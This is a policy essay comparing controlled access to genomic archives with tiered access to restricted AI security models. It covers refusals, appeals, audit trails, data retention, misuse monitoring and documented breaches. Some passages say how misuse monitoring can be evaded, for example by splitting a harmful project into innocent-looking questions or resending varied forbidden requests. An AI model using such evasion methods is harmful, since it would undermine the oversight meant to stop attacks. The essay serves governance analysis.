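At NIH, federal employees review the requests, so a university scientist who deposited data can't block a rival's request. But NIH's own scientists also apply for these data, so its staff sometimes rule on colleagues' requests. According to NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)*, some committees serve a single institute, one covers four institutes that study addiction, ageing and mental health, and others each oversee the data from one project, such as The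 Cancer Genome Atlas.

Under the European system, the scientists who collected the data often decide who else may use it. They know the participants and the consent forms best, but they may also want to keep the data from competitors. A group that spent ten years recruiting patients and plans five more papers has little reason to help another group publish first.

The China Kadoorie Biobank, a large health study run partly from Oxford, limits this conflict by sending every rejected application to an independent access committee, so its own staff don't have the final say. A further oversight body can hear any dispute. Our Future Health, a British programme, has a related problem because its partners also want the data. According to *The Access Board*, the programme's board holds partners to the same standards as other applicants.

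At UK Biobank, staff run standard checks, and the principal investigator or a deputy makes a recommendation. The Access Committee must confirm the result, and contentious cases usually go to that committee or to the board. Staff can only recommend a refusal, which the committee may overrule, according to *UK Biobank*, a guide for applicants from Yale School of Public Health.

UK Biobank is less likely than a small research group to see applicants as rivals. It probably has an incentive to approve applications, because it charges for access and its reputation depends on what researchers discover. It has a conflict-of-interest policy that covers its board, committees and chief executive, but its oversight isn't fully independent. UK Biobank (2026) disclosed that the chair of its Access Committee sat on the panel that reviewed an incident in April 2026.

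AI companies have no equivalent of the Access Committee. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and no outside body has to confirm its refusals. If a customer wanted approval for a security product similar to one Anthropic sold, Anthropic would be ruling on a competitor's application.

Companies also have a financial reason to approve large customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, which develops a rival model, had access to Mythos through the invitation-only Project Glasswing, so Anthropic has not shut out all its competitors. A start-up with a competing security product would be a better test of how Anthropic treats competitors, because the company would lose much less by refusing it.

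### AI companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* set out the case against selective access in June 2026. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models, and a few AI companies decide who gets it. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also noted that selective access lets the companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers.

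How much a refusal matters depends on what the refused firm could use instead. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a British and American government test of Kimi K3, the best open-weight model at hacking in July 2026, on 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser engine. Kimi K3 never used a flaw to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the results are closer to what an approved user would get than to what the public would. At least in July, a refused security firm was therefore losing a real advantage.

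OpenAI lets in everyone who passes a standard check. When it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers." On its application form, OpenAI concedes that verification won't prevent all misuse, but argues that verification and its other safeguards let it serve more defenders.

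Anthropic started with a much smaller group for Mythos Preview. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at the launch of its public Fable 5 model and that the model's safeguards would catch some legitimate security work.

The two companies' policies have since become more similar. OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Anthropic now lets individuals apply for reduced safeguards on Mythos, while members of OpenAI's lower tier still get standard safeguards on its strongest models. Anthropic may now be more generous to independent researchers than OpenAI is.

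Some advocates of open science worry that commercial interests also distort how companies judge the danger. In his National Academies talk, Gitter argued that mixing commercial interests with biosecurity risks makes the risk assessment worse. A company could understate a risk because it needs revenue, or overstate it because calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful the model is. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI companies' need for investment affects some of their public warnings.

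Outsiders can check some of these warnings. The flaws that Mythos Preview found were real, so Anthropic's warning about the model was more than marketing. A claim that a model would help someone make a biological weapon is harder to check, because publishing the evidence could be dangerous. An outside assessor would therefore help most in biology.

Academics have the opposite incentive. A University of Virginia researcher who serves on promotion committees wrote in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that these committees reward open code and open weights, and that most wouldn't value a managed-access release as highly. A scientist who restricts access to a risky model may therefore hurt their own chances of promotion.

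### When the government decides

In June 2026, the US government took over some of these decisions. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners reportedly included more than 100 American institutions (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Fable 5 returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

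OpenAI accepted a similar limit without a formal ban. At the administration's request, it first released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 government-approved customers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). OpenAI did not name the customers, and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

A government has some advantages in deciding who gets access. It may have intelligence about an applicant that no company can see, it doesn't profit from each approval, and voters can remove it. But those advantages depend on a process that people can examine. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the Commerce Department acted without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said the arrangement had no law, process or oversight.

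Security experts also disputed the evidence. More than 50 security leaders asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He isn't a neutral observer either, because his company sells AI security, but published criteria would have let others check his claims and the government's.

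The government also had conflicts of interest. O'Brien notes that it was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a national security risk. President Trump had also suggested that the government might own stakes in leading AI companies. If the government owned part of a company and also chose its customers, it would have the same conflict of interest as the company, and it could also restrict the company's competitors.

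The government also has a continuing role in reviews for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide whether the government can veto an applicant. This matters especially to foreign operators of power grids or payment systems, who would have to describe their most sensitive testing to a company that shares the review with another country's government.

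### Nationality as a criterion

Genomic archives have already excluded whole countries. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from NIH's controlled-access data. NIH issued the notice on 2 April, and it took effect two days later. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the bar also ended projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*).

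NIH's rule depends on where an institution is, while the Commerce Department's rule depended on a person's nationality. Under NIH's notice, a Chinese citizen working at a Canadian university could still use dbGaP through that university. Under the Commerce Department's June order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give Mythos to a German engineer at an American security firm.

The best argument for barring applicants by country is that some governments can force an institution to hand over whatever it has. An honest geneticist in such a country may be unable to refuse, and US courts couldn't do much about it afterwards. NIH (2025) justified its wider security rules partly by the need to protect Americans' health data from foreign adversaries. An applicant's location is also much easier to check than their intentions.

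A country bar excludes many honest people, and the few dishonest ones it is meant to stop have ways around it. For example, a foreign intelligence service could recruit someone at an institution in a permitted country. Experts in genetics and cancer told Yicai Global that NIH's decision would affect important international research projects.

In computer security, barring foreigners also harms the country that imposes the bar. Many security teams include foreign nationals, and one critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching, split teams and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Much of the software that foreign defenders repair is also used in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski add that allies who fear losing access will build their own systems, as Europe built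 the Galileo satellites to avoid depending on American GPS.

Barring people based on their location is easier to justify for genomic files, which NIH can't take back, than for defensive use of a hosted model. The case for a bar is stronger when the model is used for offensive work or biology.

Country limits may soon reach more genomic archives. NIH (2025) proposed in a draft policy that other repositories holding controlled human data from NIH-supported research should also restrict sharing with the listed countries. The proposal was still under consideration in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, warned in its comments of extra administrative work, especially for institutions with less experience or money. AI companies also restrict access by location. OpenAI offers its cyber programme only in some regions, and people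 elsewhere can't get approval regardless of their evidence.

### Delays after approval and in emergencies

Approval from an AI company doesn't always mean a researcher can start work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) looked at 15 programmes that give academics access to advanced AI or computing power, and analysed the 10 that met its criteria. Most offered free credits or seats on ordinary models, so the results apply more to academic access in general than to reduced safeguards.

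Lavinda expected to find many hidden institutional requirements but found only three across the 10 programmes. Nine stated who could apply. They were much vaguer about what happened next:

| What the programmes left out | Programmes, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 |
| Who is responsible for use and for added participants | 5 to 7 |
| A clear route from the award to the intended use without further action by the institution | 8 or 9 |

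The ranges come from two separate AI-assisted readings of the same documents. The readings often disagreed about individual programmes on the last question (kappa 0.28), and the count includes unclear cases as well as confirmed obstacles. It doesn't show that researchers in eight or nine programmes got stuck.

Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace for a research team, then asked her university whether supervised students could use it with public data. University policy required a review even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after the system created a ticket, nobody had given a substantive reply. This is a single case, told by the person waiting, so it can't show how common the problem is. But an AI company could count a grant like this as a success while the researcher still lacked permission to use it.

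dbGaP avoids part of this problem because an unwilling university can stop a request before the committee sees it. AI companies could ask academic applicants for the same confirmation. Lavinda suggests that they also report how many approved researchers start work and how long it takes them.

In an outbreak, even a short delay could do harm. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia researcher, applies the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the first coronavirus genome on 10 January, and vaccine developers used the early data to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how mutations helped the virus enter cells or evade antibodies might have fallen into the two most restricted levels.

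Bloomfield and colleagues propose that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. For COVID-19, however, a panel would have had to act in January 2020, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. One answer is to approve laboratories in advance and agree on what would trigger emergency access, such as a health agency's request. Reviewers would then finish the slow work of vetting before an emergency began, though a dishonest laboratory could also gain approval this way.

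### What a fair refusal needs

A fair process should give refused applicants a reason, let someone else review the decision, and publish enough figures for outsiders to see who gets refused. Genomic systems do more of this than AI companies, but few do all of it.

| | Reasons given | Who looks again |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | A comment on each rejection | The committee, after the applicant revises and resubmits |
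| China Kadoorie Biobank | A summary, sometimes with advice on resubmitting | An independent committee, then a further oversight body |
| UK Biobank | Reasons, with suggestions where applicable | The Access Committee |
| Anthropic | None promised | Anthropic, if the applicant reapplies |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Support can't give details of the checks | OpenAI, if it offers another attempt |

Of these, only China Kadoorie Biobank clearly has someone new review a refusal. NIH gives reasons for a refusal but describes no separate appeal. This works well enough when an applicant named the wrong official, but less well when the committee misread the project. An older UK Biobank Q&A gave applicants three months to ask for reconsideration, but the Access Committee that made the decision would also hear the appeal, at its next quarterly meeting.

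OpenAI's process shows why giving reasons for a refusal matters. In the OpenAI forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that their application kept failing even though the identity check had succeeded. A colleague on the same team had been accepted after a few tries. Support staff replied that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the process "does not support retries or appeals". OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but support staff still can't override a decision.

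OpenAI also removed some individuals who already had access to its lower tier, after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under its current rules, with no guarantee of approval. One user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) reported losing access because of the fault after more than a month, then failing the new check. Either the first approval or the later refusal may have been a mistake, and without a reason the user cannot tell which.

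Companies have grounds for keeping some reasons for refusal vague, because an attacker who learns exactly which document failed can forge a better one. But a company could safely tell applicants that their region is ineligible, that their certificate has expired or that the work they described falls outside the tier. It could keep its fraud signals secret but let a second reviewer see them.

That reviewer should not report to the sales team or to the person who made the first decision. For disputes involving a competitor, the company would need an outsider, such as a retired security official or an academic with no stake in either business. Using an outside panel for every two-day application would be slow and expensive, so companies could reserve it for the higher tiers, withdrawals of access and applications from competitors.

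Publishing statistics carries less risk than giving reasons. NIH publishes the number of approvals and disapprovals for each committee, so outsiders can see whether one refuses far more requests than another. UK Biobank publishes a list of projects with the applicant and a lay summary. The British campaign group medConfidential (2026) noticed large gaps in the application numbers and couldn't tell whether they meant anything. UK Biobank could settle this by publishing how many applications were refused and how many were withdrawn.

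The most useful figures for AI companies to publish would be refusals by tier, country, size of organisation and whether the applicant competes with the company. Companies might need to combine small groups so that nobody could identify a refused firm. If start-ups were refused twice as often as large firms with the same certificates, the company would have to explain why, and applicants would have better evidence of favouritism than anecdotes.

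## Records and monitoring after approval

Figures on refusals show who failed to get into a programme. To find out what the approved users did, an outsider needs an audit trail, which is a set of records that can answer six questions:

- Who applied?
- What did they say they would do?
- Who approved the request, and why?
- Who used the access?
- What did they do with it?
- What did they report afterwards?

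Live monitoring aims to catch misuse as it happens, while an audit trail is a record that can be examined later. A company can have one without the other. For example, it might use a classifier to block requests but store nothing, or store every request but have nobody look at them until the police ask.

### Reports and destruction certificates

NIH's current user agreement still requires a yearly progress report on dbGaP projects. Under the 2015 model agreement, researchers use the report to list their publications and any patents, describe how they used the data, and outline their plans if they want to renew. They must also disclose any breach of the terms and explain what they did about it, so NIH learns about researchers' conduct mainly from the researchers themselves.

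The same model agreement sets a shorter deadline for security incidents. The researcher and institution must tell the committee within 24 hours of identifying any unauthorised sharing, security breach or accidental release. They must then send a detailed written report within three business days, and NIH may also conduct its own investigation.

When a project closes, researchers must destroy the data, including cloud backups and any individual-level data they derived from the originals. They may keep only what the law, their institution's policies or publication practices require. Both the researcher and the institution certify the destruction on a sample form from one NIH repository, the NIDDK Central Repository's *Certificate of Destruction/Disposition*. At the University of California, San Diego, the signing official reviews each project when it starts, renews and closes, and wants written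 confirmation from the IT department that the computers are secure (UC San Diego's *Data use agreement*).

A certificate identifies who is responsible if a copy turns up later, but it can't prove that no copy exists, because the signing official has no practical way to search every laptop and memory stick in a laboratory.

### The 2019 audit and the 2025 security standard

The US health department's Office of Inspector General, which audits NIH from outside the agency, reviewed 20 approved requests from foreign researchers for access to genomic data in *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health to Strengthen Controls* (2019). It found that all 20 had followed NIH policy. NIH's records were therefore good enough for an outsider to retrace those decisions. But the auditors chose the 20 requests by judgement rather than at random, and even a random sample of that size with no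 failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

The auditors found much weaker checks on what happened after approval. NIH verified that its own researchers had completed security training, but it didn't check whether foreign researchers had, or whether their institutions had a security plan. NIH agreed to consider making training a requirement but refused to add checks on foreign researchers, arguing that institutions had already agreed to the rules and that policing investigators directly would be inefficient. NIH also noted, correctly, that a training course wouldn't stop somebody with bad intentions, but training and planning can still prevent careless leaks.

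Much of the audit concerned national security, and NIH had a stronger objection to this part. It pointed out that the auditors relied mainly on one FBI agent's testimony about a "theoretical risk", which they had not verified.

Since 25 January 2025, NIH has required researchers to attest that the computers holding their data meet NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information on outside systems. COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2024), written for research institutions, says the standard is much stricter than NIH's earlier guidance and the costs are substantial. NIH first applied the standard to genomic archives, then extended it in February 2026 to downloads from all its designated controlled-access repositories, according to the USC Department of Contracts and Grants' *NIH Security Best Practices for Users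 of NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026).

An attestation doesn't show whether an institution already meets the whole standard or has only planned the remaining work. NIH wouldn't postpone the deadline, but it lets institutions attest if they have assessed their gaps and written a plan to close them, according to its webinar answers recorded in the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025).

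The standard does improve the audit trail. Its logging rules, quoted in *NIST SP 800-171 & CMMC 2.0*, require organisations to be able to trace each action to an individual user and to synchronise their clocks so time stamps are reliable. In *NIH Research Data*, Western University in Canada tells its researchers to log access and changes to NIH data and keep the logs for a year. Washington University in St. Louis is moving NIH data off individual laboratory servers and into certified facilities, according to its *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security*. But these logs belong to the universities, so NIH has to ask for them.

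### Downloads and trusted research environments

An archive can record who downloaded a file and when. Once the file is on the researcher's computer, opening it sends nothing back to the archive. A researcher who used diabetes data for a forbidden asthma study, or gave a friend a copy, would leave the same record at dbGaP as one who followed the rules.

One partial remedy is to hide a different mark in each copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to its recipient. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest this for pathogen data but note that marks that survive editing are hard to make. The marks must also leave the data accurate enough for research.

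In a trusted research environment, the data stay on the platform and only checked results leave, so the operator can record every login, analysis and exported file. Some platforms publish a log of every job that researchers run on real data.

The operator can also monitor users' behaviour without reading their research. Bloomfield and colleagues give as examples a surge in downloads, a login from an unexpected country and suspicious downloads a week before somebody leaves their job. They acknowledge that platforms lack good data on normal behaviour, so this monitoring may raise many false alarms.

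These advantages depend on controlling what leaves the platform. NIH's All of Us programme holds health data from more than a million volunteers, and its policy forbids researchers from downloading detailed participant data. Auditors who visited in March 2024 found that the platform warned users who tried to do so, but allowed the download if they ticked a box promising to follow the rules (HHS Office of Inspector General, *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, 2025). The auditors did not test whether anyone had made such a download.

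The platform's operator said that its software couldn't distinguish participants' data from other files. NIH said that researchers need to download their results to publish them and that it had other controls to limit the risk. UK Biobank has had a similar problem with users exporting data from its platform.

A hosted AI model is rather like a trusted research environment, because all requests run on the provider's computers or those of its cloud partners. The provider could in principle record everything, but how much it does record depends mostly on customer privacy concerns.

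### What AI companies store

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its cyber programme, apart from some exempt organisations. Since June 2026, it has stored prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days, including for most business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, which can be hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, sent in the hope that one gets through.

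By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read those that automated systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

The cyber programme requires human review of flagged requests by default. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support this review, so Anthropic currently offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations that are exempt from data retention.

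OpenAI also stores prompts and answers from its developer interface for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs to keep them to prevent harm (OpenAI's *Your data*). Customers can apply for zero data retention, but approval for the Daybreak cyber programme doesn't include it. OpenAI can withdraw this exemption for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, and may then store flagged content and have people read it. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn a dishonest customer. It also can't recover conversations it never stored.

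The stored text is more useful if the company can tell who wrote it. Anthropic assigns access by role or workspace, which narrows down who could have made a request. On Team plans, however, every user has access. In the two higher tiers, developer console customers must also turn off API keys, which colleagues can easily share.

OpenAI's biology terms rely more on the customer's own supervision. The customer declares that it has a named person who oversees access and deals with insider threats, and that it has channels for reporting misconduct. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual misuse, unauthorised access or breach of the terms. This covers more than NIH's 24-hour rule, but the terms set no deadline for a detailed follow-up report. The rule works only if somebody at the customer organisation notices the problem and is willing to report it.

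Neither these terms nor Anthropic's guide to its cyber programme requires a regular report on how customers used their access. A short report every few months could be worthwhile, because the company could compare it with the stored requests, which NIH can't do for downloaded data.

### Monitoring without reading the text

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have good reasons to want zero data retention. Their prompts may include privileged legal advice or drug-safety reports, and regulations may limit who can read them. But OpenAI's original safety checks for zero data retention assessed each exchange separately, so they could miss a harmful project split into 20 innocent-looking questions.

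Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describe the systems the two companies have designed to address this.

| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's own systems, or OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls |
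| What looks for misuse | Automated checks on a rolling window of requests | Automated checks across related requests |
| Who receives alerts | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the category and severity |
| Who can read the text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

OpenAI previewed its system in August 2026 and now tells GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero data retention to set it up. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from the autumn, and its guide to the cyber programme still describes it as not yet generally available. In the meantime, organisations exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can use the cyber programme with zero data retention for internal security work.

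Both systems suit cases where the bank is honest but an employee is dishonest or a password has been stolen. The bank's security team gets the alert, can read the conversation and has the authority to act. With Anthropic's system, the customer also has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

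These arrangements work much less well if the approved firm is dishonest, because the alert goes to the people misusing the model. OpenAI would at least learn the type of activity and its severity, and could suspend the account. But its staff couldn't read the conversation to check whether the alert was a mistake unless the firm chose to share it. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it would also receive the alert, or what would happen if a customer ignored one.

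Competition may push companies towards keeping less data. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes OpenAI's system as a way to compete with Anthropic. A company that insists on reading flagged conversations may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if its monitoring is better. A shared minimum standard for restricted models would reduce that pressure.

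### An investigation six months later

Suppose an AI company approves a security testing firm on 1 March. In April, one of the firm's employees uses the model to write a hacking tool and sells it. On 1 September, police find the tool on a criminal's laptop, with messages showing that it came from someone at the firm.

If the company stores conversations for 30 days and its classifier didn't flag the April requests, the company deleted them in May. By September, assuming steady use, it would hold only about a sixth of the firm's unflagged conversations since approval. Evidence of misuse is therefore least likely to survive when the classifier didn't flag it at the time.

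In the genomic equivalent, a university would get approval on 1 March, and its copy of the participants' genomes would appear on a public website on 1 September. The table compares what investigators could learn in each case.

| Question | dbGaP download | Trusted research environment | AI model with 30-day storage | AI model where the customer holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applied, and what did they claim? | Yes, and much of it is public | Yes | Yes, from the company's files | Yes, from the company's files |
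| Who approved it, and why? | The committee is known and auditors can retrace the decision | Depends on the platform | Only if the company recorded its reasons | Only if the company recorded its reasons |
| Who used the access? | Named users, plus the university's logs | Users in the platform's login records | Assigned users, plus any account records | Assigned users, plus the customer's logs |
| What did they do? | Downloaded the files; anything later depends on the university's logs | Analyses they ran and files they took out | The last 30 days and anything flagged | Only what the customer kept and will share |
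| What did they report? | Any incidents; the first yearly report isn't due yet | Depends on the platform | Any incidents, under OpenAI's biology terms | Any incidents, under OpenAI's biology terms |

The genomic records document what the researcher promised, but contain much less about what happened after the download. An AI company has excellent evidence of what users did, but may keep it for only a month. With zero data retention, OpenAI still collects account information and usage statistics, which might show that an employee's account was heavily used in April, but not what the employee asked.

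Better records would also protect honest firms. If a thief had stolen the employee's password, a record of a login from an unfamiliar computer could help clear both the employee and the firm.

AI companies could delete the text after 30 days but keep, for two years, a record of who sent each request, when, to which model and whether a classifier flagged it. That record could narrow 75 suspects to a few, though it wouldn't prove who wrote the hacking tool. Keeping the reviewer's name and reasons for each approval would cost even less and reveal nothing about customers' later work.

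### The cost of keeping records

Stored conversations are valuable to thieves. The 75-person security team imagined earlier, which sent 750,000 requests a year, would have about 62,500 in storage at any time. These could include unfixed flaws, working exploits and details of clients' networks. A biotech company's conversations might reveal a drug it hasn't patented. Storing conversations for thirty days is a compromise, since each extra month would help investigators but also give a thief more to steal.

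If customers store their own logs, a single break-in at the AI company wouldn't expose everyone's conversations. But each customer then has to protect its own logs, and small firms may do this worse than the AI company would. Genomic researchers face a milder version of this trade-off in a trusted research environment, where the operator can see their unpublished work.

Outsiders also need a way to check that companies keep the records they promise and act on the alerts. The inspector general published what NIH had failed to check, along with NIH's objections. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to their access programmes mention no outside audit of their approvals or logs. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine a random sample of approvals and check what the company did about some flagged conversations. The auditor could also send forbidden requests from an approved account to see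 whether anyone noticed, much as the All of Us auditors tried to download participant data.

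## Documented failures

Controlled access to NIH's genomic data has failed at least 63 times since 2007, according to government records described in the New York Times investigation *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026). The incidents include improper releases of data, research for purposes NIH had not approved, and security lapses that exposed data to theft. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests over the same period, so there was about one known incident for every 1,460 approvals.

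The true rate of violations is probably higher. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NIH lacked the resources to monitor every download properly and might be missing violations that researchers didn't report.

The best-documented cases had different causes, and stricter vetting would have prevented only some of them. One applicant misled NIH about his research. Researchers at UK Biobank accidentally published participants' records, and other people exported records through colleagues' accounts and offered them for sale. In the main AI case, people used a restricted model without going through the company's review.

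### A misleading application

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 American children since 2015, using brain scans, clinical tests and DNA samples. Its organisers promised families they would guard the data closely. In one promotional cartoon, a child said it felt good to know that scientists were taking steps to keep their information safe.

The misuse began with another study, the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, which had collected similar data from about 9,500 children. In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked NIH for the data. He said he was studying differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women.

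Emails that surfaced in a later lawsuit show that Pesta was working with a group that wanted to study race and intelligence, a topic its members thought NIH would refuse. A month before the application, John Fuerst, a graduate student in the group, had told Pesta that a focus on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get the data. Pesta later sent NIH updates on further research he wanted to do, but according to court records none explicitly described the group's real aim. Pesta denies misleading NIH and says his research was scientifically sound.

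NIH's checks on the applicant would not have helped, because Pesta really was a professor at the university. Only the review of his stated purpose could have stopped him, and the reviewers had to rely on his description of it. A study of sex differences in the brain would have looked like an ordinary use of the data.

British authorities had blocked another member of the group, the Danish blogger Emil Kirkegaard, and his European colleagues from the country's genetic data because they were not "bona fide researchers". In the United States the group didn't need to pass such a test because it had a professor who was eligible to apply. Kirkegaard also suggested in an email that the group could get more datasets by describing its studies in ordinary medical terms.

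The group broke other rules after NIH approved the request, in ways NIH could not see. Pesta and Fuerst analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home. Without NIH's permission, Pesta also uploaded children's genetic data to a foreign DNA laboratory to predict their skin colour.

The group exposed itself in August 2019 by publishing a paper in *Psych*, an online journal that Pesta edited. The paper argued that people of mixed race with more European ancestry were more intelligent and that genes were probably the reason. Other scientists criticised it for discounting non-genetic explanations. The data included the parents' education but not their income or employment, so the analysis couldn't account for differences in either.

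The paper also had nothing to do with the sex differences Pesta had described to NIH. In September 2019, a month after publication and about 17 months after the application, NIH told him to stop working with the data and opened an investigation.

NIH might never have noticed if the group had kept its results private. Kirkegaard had written in the same email that unpublished analyses would still be useful because they would let the group "validate our beliefs privately".

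### Approval during an investigation

NIH approved Pesta's request for the ABCD data about a year after opening the investigation and before finishing it. NIH did not answer when the Times asked why.

This failure differed from the first because NIH already had reason to be suspicious of the applicant by 2020, whereas in 2018 it would have had to see through a misleading statement. NIH divides its data among many committees, so the people reviewing the second request may not have known about the investigation into the first dataset. That is only a guess, but NIH could close such a gap fairly easily by showing every reviewer an applicant's open investigations.

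An open investigation doesn't prove guilt, so an automatic refusal would be unfair to any researcher NIH later cleared. NIH could instead have postponed its decision until the investigation ended. AI companies that run separate cyber and biology programmes could make the same mistake if the reviewers in one programme can't see what investigators have found in the other.

NIH approved Pesta to use the ABCD data. Before his access ended in 2021, he passed the data to someone who had no permission to use them. The study's leaders learned of the misuse when a researcher told them about posts on social media, according to the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*. The letter doesn't include the date of that warning.

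The study's leaders had decided not to tell families about the misuse, partly because they feared causing distress and giving the claims more publicity. Many parents and children first learned of it from the Times in January 2026, more than five years after NIH approved the request. Several told the newspaper that they would never have taken part if they had known the data could be used in this way.

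A second deception involving the ABCD data occurred in 2024, when an unidentified researcher in China, who was barred from receiving the data, obtained them by faking an affiliation with an American university. NIH said it had since made changes to prevent a repeat, but there is no public account of how the researcher got past its checks or how NIH found out.

That deception should have been easier to catch than the first. A reviewer can ask a university whether someone works there, using contact details that don't come from the applicant, but no similar check would have revealed what Pesta planned to do with the Philadelphia data.

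### The dispute over 16 papers

The Times reported that the group had used the children's data to produce at least 16 papers claiming to find biological evidence for racial differences in intelligence. The ABCD Study's scientists replied in *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* that none of the 16 had used ABCD data. They said that the papers' author had published nothing from those data, but that the associate he gave the data to had since published results in online journals.

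The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The Times article covers two studies of children, and the 2019 paper used the Philadelphia data. The Times also reports that NIH suspended Pesta's access before he published anything based on the ABCD Study, which is consistent with the scientists' reply.

But the Times attributes the 16 papers to the group and emphasises the group's reliance on ABCD data. It also describes a 2024 book by Fuerst and his colleagues that compiled many of their papers and mentioned the ABCD Study about 200 times. The scientists' reply attributes the 16 papers to one author. Settling the number would require a list of the papers and the data each one used.

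The number affects how much harm came from the ABCD data in particular, but it changes little about the access system's failure. Both sides agree that an applicant misled NIH and that someone without permission published research from the ABCD data.

### Health records posted with computer code

Researchers with approved UK Biobank projects accidentally exposed participants' records. Their contracts forbade them to share the data outside their own systems. But journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data along with it to public sites such as GitHub.

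Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants in March 2026 that the organisation had first found such a leak in 2022. It found more as journals encouraged more researchers to share their code. UK Biobank introduced compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication and daily automated searches of the sites where researchers share code.

Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* cites a Guardian investigation which found that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal notices to have leaked data removed. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants.

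The failure was in the researcher's own review of the files before uploading them. More than 20,000 scientists had approval to use UK Biobank's data. If one in 1,000 uploaded the wrong files by mistake, about 20 leaks would result, even if every applicant had been honest. Better vetting would do little to prevent this, because a distinguished professor can upload the wrong folder as easily as a student can.

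The daily searches shorten the time a file stays public, but they can't prevent somebody from copying it first. According to medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), UK Biobank sent legal notices only after it had failed to identify or contact the researcher responsible. The campaign group concludes that UK Biobank doesn't know who its users are. That goes a little too far, because some researchers may have ignored UK Biobank's emails, as the group acknowledges.

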